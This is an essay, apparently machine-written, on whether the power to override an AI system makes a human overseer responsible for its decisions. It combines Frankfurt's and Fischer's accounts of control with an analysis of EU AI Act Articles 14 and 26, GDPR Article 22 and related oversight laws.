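# Legal human-oversight requirements: does the power to override an AI system ground responsibility?

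## Two kinds of control over a machine's decisions

In human oversight of artificial intelligence, a person, the overseer, monitors an AI system while it is in use and can intervene in what it does. Its advocates want it both to catch errors before they do harm and to have someone who is responsible if harm still occurs. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems, meaning those in the categories that the Act subjects to its strictest requirements. A person must be able to disregard, reverse or stop the output of such a system. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes such oversight as a central safeguard. Philosophers have argued for more than fifty years about whether people are responsible for what they do only if they could have done otherwise. The legal duty and the philosophical dispute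 both bear on whether the power to override a machine makes the person who holds it responsible for the machine's decisions.

Suppose a computer system in a welfare office reviews claimants' files and decides whose benefits should stop, and a caseworker must confirm each decision. She can reverse any of them, but she confirms hundreds a day and reverses almost none. She arguably controls these decisions, since no payment stops without her and she could have kept any payment going by reversing the decision. One could also argue that the system decides and she passes its decisions on.

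The caseworker is fictional, but offices like hers exist. In Polish job centres, according to the Berlin research institute HIIG, an algorithm sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. Some of the data came from a computer-based interview that offered 22 fixed answers to the question about the main obstacle to returning to work. The mechanism confused both clerks and applicants.

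### Responsibility and the power to do otherwise

Being morally responsible for something means being an appropriate target of praise or blame for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) takes this view from the philosopher P. F. Strawson, who included resentment and forgiveness among the attitudes involved. Legal responsibility sometimes requires less. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) points out that strict liability requires only fairly simple causal control over events, whereas criminal responsibility usually also requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity.

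Moral blame also depends on knowledge and control. In the encyclopedia's example, Kurt takes John's lunch in the cafeteria. If Kurt reasonably mistook the lunch for his own, most of us would not blame him, because he did not know what he was doing. If somebody had brainwashed him into taking it, blame would also seem out of place, because he lacked control. The natural explanation is that a brainwashed Kurt could not have done anything else. This explanation generalises to the principle of alternate possibilities, which holds that people are morally responsible for an act only if they could have acted differently. The principle is appealing partly because it seems unjust to blame people for what they could not avoid.

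Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, argued that the principle is false, though few of his contemporaries doubted it. His argument rests on an example in which Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but would rather not reveal this. Black waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If he sees, perhaps from a twitch of the face, that Jones is going to decide the wrong way, he will use a threat, a potion, hypnosis or some direct manipulation of the brain to make Jones decide and act as he wishes. But Jones decides for his own reasons to do exactly what Black wants, so Black never intervenes. Frankfurt adds in a note that a machine programmed to do what Black does would serve just as well.

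Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems exactly as responsible as he would have been without Black. Frankfurt argues that Black's readiness to intervene removed the alternatives without helping to bring about what Jones did. Without Black, Jones would have made the same decision in the same way. A fact that does not help explain why someone acted should not affect how we judge him. On Frankfurt's view, people are excused when they did something only because they could not have done otherwise.

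Philosophers have kept replying to Frankfurt's argument. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* sets out the "flicker of freedom" response, according to which Jones still has a slight alternative, because he could have withheld the sign that would have triggered the intervention. Cohen, in *Fischer's Deterministic Frankfurt-Style Argument*, discusses a charge of circularity. If the story assumes that causal determinism has removed Jones's alternatives, then calling him responsible anyway assumes what the argument was supposed to prove. Even a compatibilist, someone who thinks that responsibility can survive determinism, may be unpersuaded; *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* bluntly states that anyone Frankfurt persuades has fallen for a bad argument.

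This dispute has limited bearing on whether an overseer is responsible. The words "only if" in the principle make the power to do otherwise one of several necessary conditions of responsibility, so a person can have that power and still not be responsible. The caseworker has it hundreds of times a day, but that alone does not make her responsible, whether or not Frankfurt is right that a person can be responsible without it.

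### The learner and the instructor

*Responsibility, Control, and Omissions* (Fischer, 1997) uses the example of a car to explain what kind of control Jones had if he lacked the power to do otherwise. A driver wants to turn right in a car that works well. He signals, turns the wheel and guides the car to the right. If he had wanted to go left, the car would have gone left. In a second version, the steering has a fault that the driver doesn't know about, and any attempt to turn elsewhere would send the car to the right along precisely the same path. He turns right as before, so the fault has no effect. He steers just as he did in the working car, but this car could not have gone anywhere else.

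Both drivers have guidance control, meaning that they actually steer what happens through a decision process that is their own and responds to reasons. Only the driver of the sound car also has regulative control, which is the power to make things go differently, whether or not the driver uses it. People usually have both kinds of control at once, so we rarely need separate words for them. Fischer claims that when someone has only guidance control, that is enough for responsibility. As he told Marshall in the interview *deep control death and co*, it is all the freedom that moral responsibility requires.

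In a note, Fischer replaces the steering fault with a driving instructor in a car with dual controls. The learner steers the car to the right, and the instructor would have forced it to the right if the learner had shown any inclination to go another way. Fischer uses the example only to show that the learner is in the same position as the driver with the faulty steering, and he does not discuss the instructor's own control. But the instructor could have changed the car's course and did nothing, so he had regulative control over the turn even though the learner made it.

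In the interview, Fischer describes regulative control as a two-way power, with guidance control along both the path taken and the path not taken. By that standard, someone who has an override button but could never tell when to press it also lacks regulative control. A working override button does provide regulative control in the thinner 1997 sense, which is just the power to make things go differently.

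Whether people in this position feel responsible is a separate question, on which there is some evidence. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 participants oversee a simulated delivery drone that ran into ten critical situations. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions, and a decision aid left six, four, two or one of them selectable. Participants with one selectable action felt less responsible for a crash than the others, among whom having two, four or six made no significant difference. The single-action group felt less responsible even though all participants could also reject every action, which would not have resolved the situation.

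In the last round, every action led to a crash. Participants with several options could not have saved the drone by picking another, but they still felt more responsible than those who had no real choice. This is roughly what one would expect from Frankfurt's argument, since the sense of responsibility tracked whether participants had a choice to make. However, those with several options may well have believed that a better one was available, and their feeling responsible does not establish that they were.

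### What it takes to respond to reasons

For Fischer, an agent has guidance control of an action if it issues from the agent's own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism. A sleepwalker who turns a car's steering wheel lacks this control. "Mechanism" means the kind of process that actually led to the act, such as ordinary deliberation or an irresistible urge. To test whether it responds to reasons, we hold that kind of process fixed and ask what the agent would do if she faced different reasons. Black is therefore irrelevant to whether Jones had guidance control. If Black had stepped in, a different process would have produced Jones's act, so we can't use that case to judge the process that actually ran.

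Fischer stressed to Marshall that the behaviour must come from the capacity to respond to reasons, so it is not enough merely to have that capacity. The caseworker may be an excellent judge of files, but if she clicks to confirm out of habit, her confirmations do not come from her judgement.

Reasons-responsiveness has two parts, receptivity and reactivity. Receptivity is recognising the reasons there are, which for an overseer are the signs that an output is wrong. Reactivity is acting on a reason one has recognised, which for an overseer means overriding the output. A person can have receptivity without reactivity. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an agoraphobic who sees that someone in the street needs help and accepts that he ought to go out, but stays indoors.

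Fischer distinguishes a weak and a strong standard for how responsive the process must be. Under the weak standard, it is enough that there is one possible scenario, however remote, in which the same kind of process operates, the agent has sufficient reason to do otherwise, and she does otherwise for that reason. A caseworker who would reverse a decision only if the system cut off her own mother would meet this standard. Under the strong standard, whenever there was sufficient reason to do otherwise, the agent would recognise it, choose accordingly and act. Weak-willed people fail this test, though weakness of will is not usually an excuse. In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of their 1998 book, Fischer and Ravizza begin from the weak standard and move to a moderate one that demands a good deal of receptivity but very little reactivity.

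Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, explain both receptivity and reactivity. Receptivity requires a range of scenarios in which the agent, acting from the same kind of process, recognises sufficient reason to do otherwise, and those scenarios must form an understandable pattern. Someone who buys a concert ticket for $50 would presumably see a price of $5 million as a reason not to buy. If she would not see $6 million as such a reason, and cannot explain the difference, we should doubt that she is responsible for the purchase. Reactivity requires only one scenario in which the agent reacts to a reason to do otherwise, because Fischer and Ravizza hold that a process that can react to one such reason can react to all of them.

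Many commentators reject that last claim, and Fischer has since argued that the theory can survive without it. The claim matters for overseers because, if it is true, one well-founded reversal shows that the caseworker can act on the reasons she sees, however many other decisions she confirms. But the reversal and the confirmations must come from the same kind of process. If she reads one file in fifty carefully and clicks through the rest, the reversal is evidence only about the decisions she makes when she reads carefully. Fischer concedes that he has no explicit criterion for telling one kind of process from another. The difference is usually plain in his own examples, but it may not be in an office, where attention fades gradually over an afternoon.

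Todd and Tognazzini's own objection concerns receptivity. They imagine Tony, who recognises everyone else's pain as a reason not to slap them but cannot recognise yours, and he slaps you. The process behind the slap is receptive to reasons in a regular enough pattern and can react to them, so Tony meets the definition of guidance control. But he could not have recognised the reason not to slap you, so it seems unfair to blame him. One repair they consider is to require also that the agent be able to recognise the reason actually present. This looks like a sensible addition for overseers, because oversight produces such blind spots even in ordinary people. A caseworker may catch every mistyped date but have no way to see that the system has credited a claimant with a stranger's earnings.

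The process must also be the agent's own. On Fischer and Ravizza's account, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven present it, this means that she has taken responsibility for it. She must see that her decisions affect the world and that others may judge her for those effects, and she must have good evidence for both beliefs. Manipulation, indoctrination and strong nudging can keep the process from being her own even when it responds well to reasons.

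Fischer adds a condition, outcome sensitivity, for responsibility for an act's consequences as well as the act itself. The result in the world must be one that would have been different if the agent had acted differently and the same kind of process had followed, with no new event intervening. A caseworker whose reversals never reach the payment system does not meet this condition, however good her judgment is.

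### The overseer's seat

The learner has guidance control without regulative control. A law that requires a working override may put the overseer in the instructor's position, able to change the course but with no part in setting it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that being "in the loop" is not enough for control, since a person can be present and able to influence a system but lack the information to use that influence, or the psychological capacity to respond in time. The comparison with the instructor is a little unfair to the caseworker. The instructor does nothing, whereas the caseworker clicks, and she can exercise guidance control by clicking if the right process lies behind it. Other systems act unless someone stops them, and their overseers are responsible, if at all, for an omission.

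Whether override laws secure guidance control or only regulative control depends on what happens between a system's error and its correction. The overseer must notice that the output is wrong, which takes receptivity, and decide to override it, which takes reactivity. The override must then take effect and change the outcome from what the system would have produced alone. Finally, the overseer must own the result, having taken responsibility for the process by which she decides.

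## What human-oversight laws require

The AI Act divides oversight between the provider, which develops a system and places it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it under its own authority. For the caseworker's system, the provider might be a software company, and the deployer is the welfare agency that employs her. Article 14 mainly covers what the provider must make possible, and Article 26 covers the people the deployer assigns to oversee the system. Neither article places a duty on the overseer herself.

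### Article 14, clause by clause

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current wording in five paragraphs. Under paragraph 1, a high-risk system must be designed so that people can oversee it effectively for as long as it is in use. The paragraph mentions the interface, so a provider presumably cannot comply by building a sound model with an interface the overseer can't use.

Under paragraph 2, the aim of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, whether they arise from a system's intended use or from reasonably foreseeable misuse. This applies particularly to risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, so oversight is partly a safeguard against whatever those requirements miss. Advocates of oversight also want someone to answer for the harm that still occurs, but paragraph 2 does not mention responsibility.

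Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. Before the system goes on the market, the provider identifies measures to build into it where technically feasible, measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. For example, a provider could make the program hold every decision to stop a benefit until someone confirms it, or tell agencies to have a second official reread a sample of files. EU laws open with recitals, which explain the articles but create no duties of their own. According to *Recital 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the measures should, where appropriate, guarantee that the system has built-in limits it cannot override and responds to its human operator.

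Most of the detail is in paragraph 4, which lists five things that the system, as the provider supplies it, must enable overseers to do. Under point (a), they must be able to properly understand the system's capacities and limitations, and to monitor it so that they can detect and deal with anomalies and malfunctions. Under point (b), they must be able to remain aware of automation bias, especially where the system informs or recommends decisions that people then take. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output, or to miss what it misses, without adequate checking. Under point (c), they must be able to interpret the output correctly, with the help of any available interpretation tools.

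The last two points provide the power to override. Under point (d), overseers must be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Under point (e), they must also be able to intervene in the system's operation or halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.

| Article 14(4) | What the overseer must be able to do | Stage it serves |
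|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's strengths and limits, and watch for anomalies | Noticing |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Noticing |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Noticing |
| (d) | Choose not to use the system, or set aside or reverse an output | Deciding, and changing the outcome if the reversal takes effect |
| (e) | Intervene in the system's operation or stop it safely | Changing the outcome |

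Points (a) to (c), three of the five in Article 14, help the overseer notice errors, so the article requires more than a stop button. An overseer in the position of a driving instructor who has a brake pedal but cannot see the road would not satisfy it. These three points bring the overseer closer to regulative control in Fischer's fuller, two-way sense. They support receptivity, because someone who understands the system and reads its output correctly can recognise signs that the output is wrong.

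The list offers less support for reactivity. Point (d) gives the overseer a choice, but someone who has a choice and sees what she ought to do may still fail to do it, like the agoraphobic who stays indoors. Nothing in the list addresses the pressures that might keep an overseer from acting on her judgment, such as a queue of waiting files or a supervisor who questions every reversal. Point (b) may help a little, since a caseworker who knows she tends to defer to the system may resist doing so, but it requires only that she be aware of the tendency. The list does not mention ownership.

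Recital 73 comes closer to describing guidance control. It calls for mechanisms that guide and inform overseers so that they can make informed decisions "if, when and how to intervene". An overseer who makes such a decision and acts on it is responding to reasons. But the recital concerns the mechanisms the system should include, and it calls for even these only "as appropriate".

Paragraph 4 of Article 14 requires that overseers be "enabled" to exercise five abilities, so a provider complies by making those abilities available, as far as is "appropriate and proportionate". The article does not specify what share of errors overseers must catch, what share of outputs they must examine, or how often they may be wrong when they override. A caseworker who reverses one decision in ten and a colleague who reverses one in a thousand could both be working with a compliant system.

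Paragraph 5 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This makes human checking mandatory, whereas paragraph 4 requires only that people be able to check. Recital 73 cites the serious consequences a wrong match can have, but it also keeps the burden light. Both people may belong to the same organisation, one of them may be the system's operator, and it could be enough for the system to log their verifications automatically. Such a log would show that two people confirmed the match, but not how carefully they checked it.

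The two-person check does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. These are among the fields in which a false match could do someone the most harm.

### The people whom the deployer assigns

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Competence and training help an overseer notice errors, and authority helps her act on them. For example, a caseworker with an override button has little authority to use it if her manager has to countersign every reversal.

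The article does not define "support". One could read it as including enough time for each file, but paragraph 3 preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources and activities when carrying out the provider's oversight measures. In the first instance, the agency decides how many files the caseworker receives in a day.

Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk of the kind the Act defines, they must inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend its use. This comes closer to requiring reactivity than anything in Article 14, because someone who has recognised a reason must act on it. However, the duty falls on the deployer, which is usually an organisation, and it concerns the risk from the system as a whole, so wrongly stopping one person's benefit would not normally trigger it.

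Deployers must keep the automatic system logs they control for at least six months. If the logs record reversals, the agency could calculate its override rate (the share of outputs that overseers reject or change), but neither article requires it to.

### What "effectively" might demand

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, read Article 14 as requiring more than a person assigned to oversight, because it says people must be able to oversee a system "effectively". They define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to consciously monitor a system and intervene if necessary, in order to substantially reduce its risks. By this definition, an official who approves everything without exercising judgement is not an overseer, even if that is her job title.

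The structure of Article 14 supports treating its five abilities as means to effective oversight. Paragraph 1 requires such oversight, and the abilities listed in paragraph 4 serve to implement the paragraphs before it. If trained overseers could never find a system's errors, its provider could hardly claim that people could oversee it effectively, even if the system had every feature on the list.

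But paragraph 1 requires only that people *can* oversee the system effectively. Even on the demanding reading, the provider has to secure only a capacity for effective oversight, though this is much more than a working button. An overseer with a real capacity to recognise and correct errors has most of what reasons-responsiveness requires, but the paragraph does not require her to use that capacity. A caseworker who confirms a faulty decision out of habit can work under effective oversight arrangements and still not exercise guidance control.

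The demanding reading is also hard to apply. Baum and Laux concede that nobody has a ground truth for "safe enough", and that the effectiveness of oversight depends on a mixture of technical, individual and contextual factors. Regulators would have to choose between simple checklists that may be ineffective and expensive empirical tests, as Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) point out in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*

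### When the duties apply

Nobody has to comply with these duties yet. They were due to apply to many high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, postponed them. Articles 14 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that count as high-risk because of the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that count as high-risk under the product-safety laws listed in Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. Annex III covers decisions about public benefits, so the 2027 date is the relevant one for the caseworker's agency.

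The amending regulation justifies the delay on the grounds that technical standards arrived late and the national authorities that enforce the rules were set up late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

If a provider lawfully placed a system on the market before the relevant date, the Act applies to it only once its design changes significantly. If even one unit qualifies for this exemption, so do later units of the same type and model. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. An agency that installs such a system in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before anyone had to make it comply with Article 14.

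The amendment did not change the wording of Article 14. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the reform as a whole was more cosmetic than real and mostly gained time. This seems right for oversight. The Commission still has to issue guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, which could settle some questions the wording leaves open.

### Laws about who takes the decision

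Other laws regulate decisions according to whether a person was involved in making them. The best known is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

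The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

Read literally, the word "solely" takes a decision outside Article 22 as soon as any human contributes to it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered how far this goes in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked what data the company held on her, it told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its contractual partners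 made the actual decisions.

The German court that referred the case saw a gap in this arrangement. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring, and the lender could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score. The court also observed that the score normally determines whether and how a lender will deal with someone.

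The CJEU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, as Bristows reports in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* The score still counted as the decision even though bank staff were involved later. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court's observation that too low a score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

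The court therefore considered how much the people at the end of the process contribute, rather than their formal roles. On that test, a court might regard the system's output as the decision in the caseworker's case, because she confirms almost everything, even though she has to click. The test is still a rough measure of guidance control. Staff who follow a score in almost all cases may do so without thinking, or because they check each case and find the score sound, and the number of refusals could be the same either way.

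The wording of Article 22 may change, since the European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, reported in March that a draft from the Council, which represents the member states' governments, appeared to have dropped the changes to Article 22. In October the Council was about to begin negotiations on the package, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

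The United Kingdom kept Article 22 after leaving the EU and has since rewritten it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The Act does not otherwise define "meaningful", but it allows the government to specify by regulation what does or does not count. The new test closes the loophole for an official who merely clicks to approve a decision, but it remains unclear how much more she must contribute.

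California's 2025 regulations on automated decision-making, issued under the state's Consumer Privacy Act, are more specific. They apply when a business uses technology to make significant decisions about people, for example on loans, housing or jobs, without human involvement. Human involvement counts only if the person deciding knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews and analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. The regulations therefore require the person to actually review and analyse the output, as well as to have knowledge and authority, which are abilities much like those in Articles 14 and 26.

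The British and Californian rules mainly determine when extra protections apply, such as a right to information about the decision. Neither requires an organisation to involve a person in every such decision, so a business in California can automate a decision fully if it accepts the duties that follow.

### Constitutive and corrective roles

Baum and Laux offer a way to compare these laws by distinguishing two roles a person can have in a decision process. Her role is constitutive if the process cannot produce a decision without her contribution, and they liken her to a gate. Her role is corrective if the process reaches a decision without her by default but she can prevent, modify or override it, and they call her a switch. They think the metaphors engineers usually use, a human "in the loop" or "on the loop", have become too ambiguous to be useful.

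Baum and Laux illustrate the difference with an established scale of automation. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level six, it gives the human a limited time to veto the suggestion and then proceeds. On the scale, this is one more step towards machine authority, but they argue that the person's role has changed in kind. Suppose that benefits used to stop only when a caseworker confirmed the decision, and that after an update they stop every Friday unless she objects. She reads the same files and can save the same payments, but stopping a payment no longer requires her to act.

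Article 22 of the GDPR, on its natural reading, requires a gate, meaning that a person must take part in the decision. Article 14 of the AI Act mostly requires a switch, meaning that a person must be able to override the system. Its two-person check on biometric matches is a gate, however, because the deployer may not act until both people have confirmed the match. Baum and Laux treat all oversight as corrective by definition, so that, in that role, an overseer is not a necessary part of the process she oversees.

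This does not quite fit Article 14, which expressly mentions systems that recommend decisions for people to take. A person who takes the decision is a gate. Baum and Laux reply that one person can hold both roles, acting within the process and watching it from outside. The caseworker holds both. Baum and Laux warn that combining the roles creates conflicts of interest and invites automation bias, because she is supposed to keep a critical distance from work she takes part in.

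The constitutive role is closer to guidance control in one respect, because a gate is always part of the process that actually leads to an outcome, while an unused switch is not. Baum and Laux accept that an overseer who watches attentively and rightly leaves an output alone makes no causal difference to it. They argue that what matters is that she would have stopped a defective one. This is regulative control, which the driving instructor also has. If the overseer does intervene, she becomes necessary for the result and can then have guidance control of it.

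Being a gate is not enough to show that a person is responsible, because someone can be a necessary part of the process and contribute no judgement to it. Baum and Laux conclude that a well-prepared switch may protect people better than a careless gate. This is plausible, but it concerns protection, not responsibility. They note that their definition of an overseer resembles Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, which grounds control in reasons-responsiveness, but they deliberately avoid committing to any theory of moral responsibility.

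A person's causal role also doesn't determine how independent her judgement is of the system. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who oversees an early-warning system in intensive care. She can override its alerts, but after long use she has learned to see danger largely as the system's models represent it, and this affects even her decisions to override. They argue that effective oversight requires some capacity to assess the system independently, and that this kind of dependence erodes that capacity. Similarly, a caseworker could read every file carefully and still miss things she has learned to ignore through using the system.

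Guidance control thus needs a person whose judgement contributes to what happens, and the laws require different parts of this. Article 22, read literally, requires a person to contribute to the decision but not to exercise judgement. Article 14 requires that the overseer be equipped to judge, but not that her judgement contribute to any particular decision. California's definition comes closest to requiring both, because it counts a person as involved only if she analyses the output and then makes the decision. However, it does not require her analysis to be any good.

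### Green's survey of 41 policies

Human-oversight policies extend beyond the EU, Britain and California. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, collected 41 documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of algorithms in the public sector. Green searched for recent laws and bills on AI and privacy and followed up academic articles and news stories. The collection contains 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten manuals, policies and court cases about risk-assessment tools used in criminal justice and child welfare in the United States. Green then grouped the documents by their central principles.

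Twenty of them restrict "solely" automated decisions, mostly following Article 22. Twelve of these also give people an explicit right to human intervention after the decision. Another fourteen emphasise human discretion. Canada, for example, requires a human to make the final decision in high-impact federal cases. The developer of COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, encourages staff to override the tool's scores where appropriate.

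The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human input. They include guidance from the British data protection regulator that a decision still falls under Article 22 if an official merely rubber-stamps it. The 2025 Act has since put this idea into statute. Green also places the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act in this group. None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely, but together they suggest that people must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information without depending on its advice. These conditions closely resemble the abilities listed in Article 14.

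These counts are a better guide to Green's collection than to laws worldwide, because ten of the fourteen documents on discretion concern tools that Green selected for being controversial. Only one reader sorted the documents into types. But the criticism that follows does not depend on how common each type is.

Green makes two criticisms of all three types. The first is that people cannot perform the task. Most of the research Green reviews suggests that they judge algorithmic outputs badly and often override them in the wrong cases. If this is right, policies that provide the power to override give overseers regulative control only in the thin sense, because overseers lack the ability to use that power well.

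The second charge is that the policies legitimise flawed systems, because legislators and the public accept algorithms they would otherwise reject when a person appears to be in control. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to use COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence on the ground that the judge would have imposed it without the score.

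Green finds the reasoning circular. Scores can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no point in using them if they may only accompany sentences that judges would have reached anyway. Green similarly argues that if a policy relies on frequent overrides, the agency should improve the algorithm or stop using it.

Green argues that the same policies move blame down to the people who operate the system. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a plainly incorrect facial recognition match. The companies behind the technology blamed the operators, and the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work. The detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but holds the chief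 and the vendors more substantively responsible.

This part of the second charge does not depend on the first. Green thinks that even reliable oversight would reduce the accountability of those who design and adopt a system, because attention would still focus on the person who makes the final decision. The AI Act partly addresses this by placing duties on providers and deployers and none on the overseer. But people may still blame the caseworker, whose name is on the decision, regardless of who has the legal duties.

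## When a person is responsible for not intervening

When an AI system makes a mistake under human oversight, the usual complaint against the overseer is that she did not intervene. Asking whether she had guidance control is then ambiguous. She probably had no guidance control of the output, because the system produced it without her. But she may have had guidance control of her failure to intervene, and her responsibility for that failure depends on whether she did.

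To distinguish these, suppose the caseworker's office has installed the update that stops benefits every Friday unless she objects. Her screen still offers "reverse" and "confirm" for each decision, but "confirm" now only clears the file from her queue. The payment stops whether or not she clicks it.

### The overseer as idle intervener

With respect to the output, the caseworker resembles Black, the idle intervener in Frankfurt's example. She too leaves the decision to another party and acts only to prevent a wrong result. Frankfurt thinks we can ignore Black when we judge Jones, because Black contributes nothing to what Jones does. By the same reasoning, an overseer who never acts contributes nothing to the system's decisions. Her reliable readiness to act might count as standby control, but she still would not have steered the output.

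Frankfurt, however, asks whether Jones is responsible. Suppose Jones decides to kill someone, as Black wanted, and does so. Black could have stopped him but chose not to. Black seems responsible for not preventing the death, even though he did nothing to bring it about. An overseer can likewise be responsible for not intervening, even if she did nothing to produce the AI system's output.

The comparison does not hold when oversight fails. Black stays idle only because Jones is doing what Black wants. An overseer who lets a faulty decision through is more like Black would be if he had missed the twitch in Jones's face, or had seen it and done nothing.

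### Fischer's account of omissions

In *Responsibility and Failure*, Fischer argued that people can be responsible for an action they could not have avoided, but can be responsible for an omission only if they could have acted. By 1997 he had changed his mind and argued that guidance control is the only kind of control that responsibility requires, for both actions and omissions.

He uses the word "omission" broadly. People omit to do anything they don't do, whether or not they thought about it or could have done it. In this sense, we are all now omitting to stop the Earth's rotation. Calling something an omission therefore implies nothing about blame.

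The simplest omissions are failures to move one's body in a certain way, such as not pressing a key. A person has guidance control of such a failure if it results from his own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism. As with an action, we hold fixed the kind of process that actually operated and ask whether it responds to reasons, in this case reasons to make the movement.

Complex omissions also involve an event outside the person's body. The caseworker's failure to save a payment consists of her not clicking "reverse" and the payment stopping. A person has guidance control of a complex omission only if she failed to make some movement, that failure resulted from her own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism, and the outside event was sensitive to that failure.

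The second requirement, outcome sensitivity, here concerns what would have followed if the caseworker had made the movement. Fischer's test excludes any "triggering event" that did not actually happen, meaning an event that would have started a new causal chain towards the same result. His example of a triggering event is lightning that sets fire to a house. If a payment would have continued after a reversal, the caseworker cannot escape responsibility by pointing out that a fire might have destroyed the payment office that evening.

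Because it is hard to say what process leads to something that did not happen, Fischer treats the mechanism of an omission as whatever leads to what the agent does instead. If a man walks along a beach instead of jumping in to save a drowning child, we examine what led him to keep walking. The caseworker clicks "confirm" instead of "reverse", so we examine what led her to click "confirm", which could have been a judgement about the file or just habit.

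### When the override would have failed

Fischer tests the account on several cases. In Sloth, John sees a child struggling in the sea and believes he could save it with very little effort, but he can't be bothered. Unknown to him, the child will drown one second after he decides not to help. In Shark, the child would have survived for longer, but sharks would have eaten John on the way. In Rain Dance, Sue hates the local farmers and believes she could end a drought by dancing, so she deliberately doesn't dance.

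John may well be responsible for deciding not to help and for not trying, but he is not responsible for failing to save the child. Sue may be responsible for not dancing, but not for failing to end the drought. The processes that led them not to move respond to reasons, but the child would have drowned and the drought would have continued whether or not they moved.

Fischer's cases have parallels in the caseworker's work, though he does not discuss oversight. Suppose she sees that the system has counted a claimant's pension twice. She believes that one click would correct the error, but she wants to go home, so she clicks "confirm" instead.

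In one office, the system has already sent its instructions to the bank, so a reversal would come too late, as in Sloth. In another, a validation rule she has never heard of rejects every reversal, as in Shark. In a third, nobody connected the button to the payment system, as in Sue's case. On Fischer's account, she is responsible in all three offices for ignoring the error and not trying to correct it, but not for failing to save the payment.

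The same reasoning limits the credit she can take. In Flat Tire, a thug is tempted to rob a rich old man in a stranded Mercedes but decides against it. He doesn't know that armed mafiosi are guarding the car and would have killed him if he had tried. Fischer allows that the thug may be responsible for not trying to rob the man, but not for not robbing him. Similarly, a caseworker who resists the temptation to restore a friend's rightly stopped benefit deserves credit for not trying, but she cannot also take credit for not restoring it if the validation rule would have rejected the reversal.

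Two further cases come from the philosopher Alison McIntyre, whom Fischer quotes. In the first version, a forest ranger has a duty to light a backfire that would stop an approaching forest fire, but is too lazy to do it. Unknown to the ranger, the petrol has leaked out of the truck and the matches are in a puddle. McIntyre and Fischer agree that the ranger is not responsible for failing to stop the fire. A caseworker whose button usually works but has lost its connection that afternoon is in the same position. If she knew of the fault last week and failed to report it, she may be responsible because of that earlier failure, but that is a separate question.

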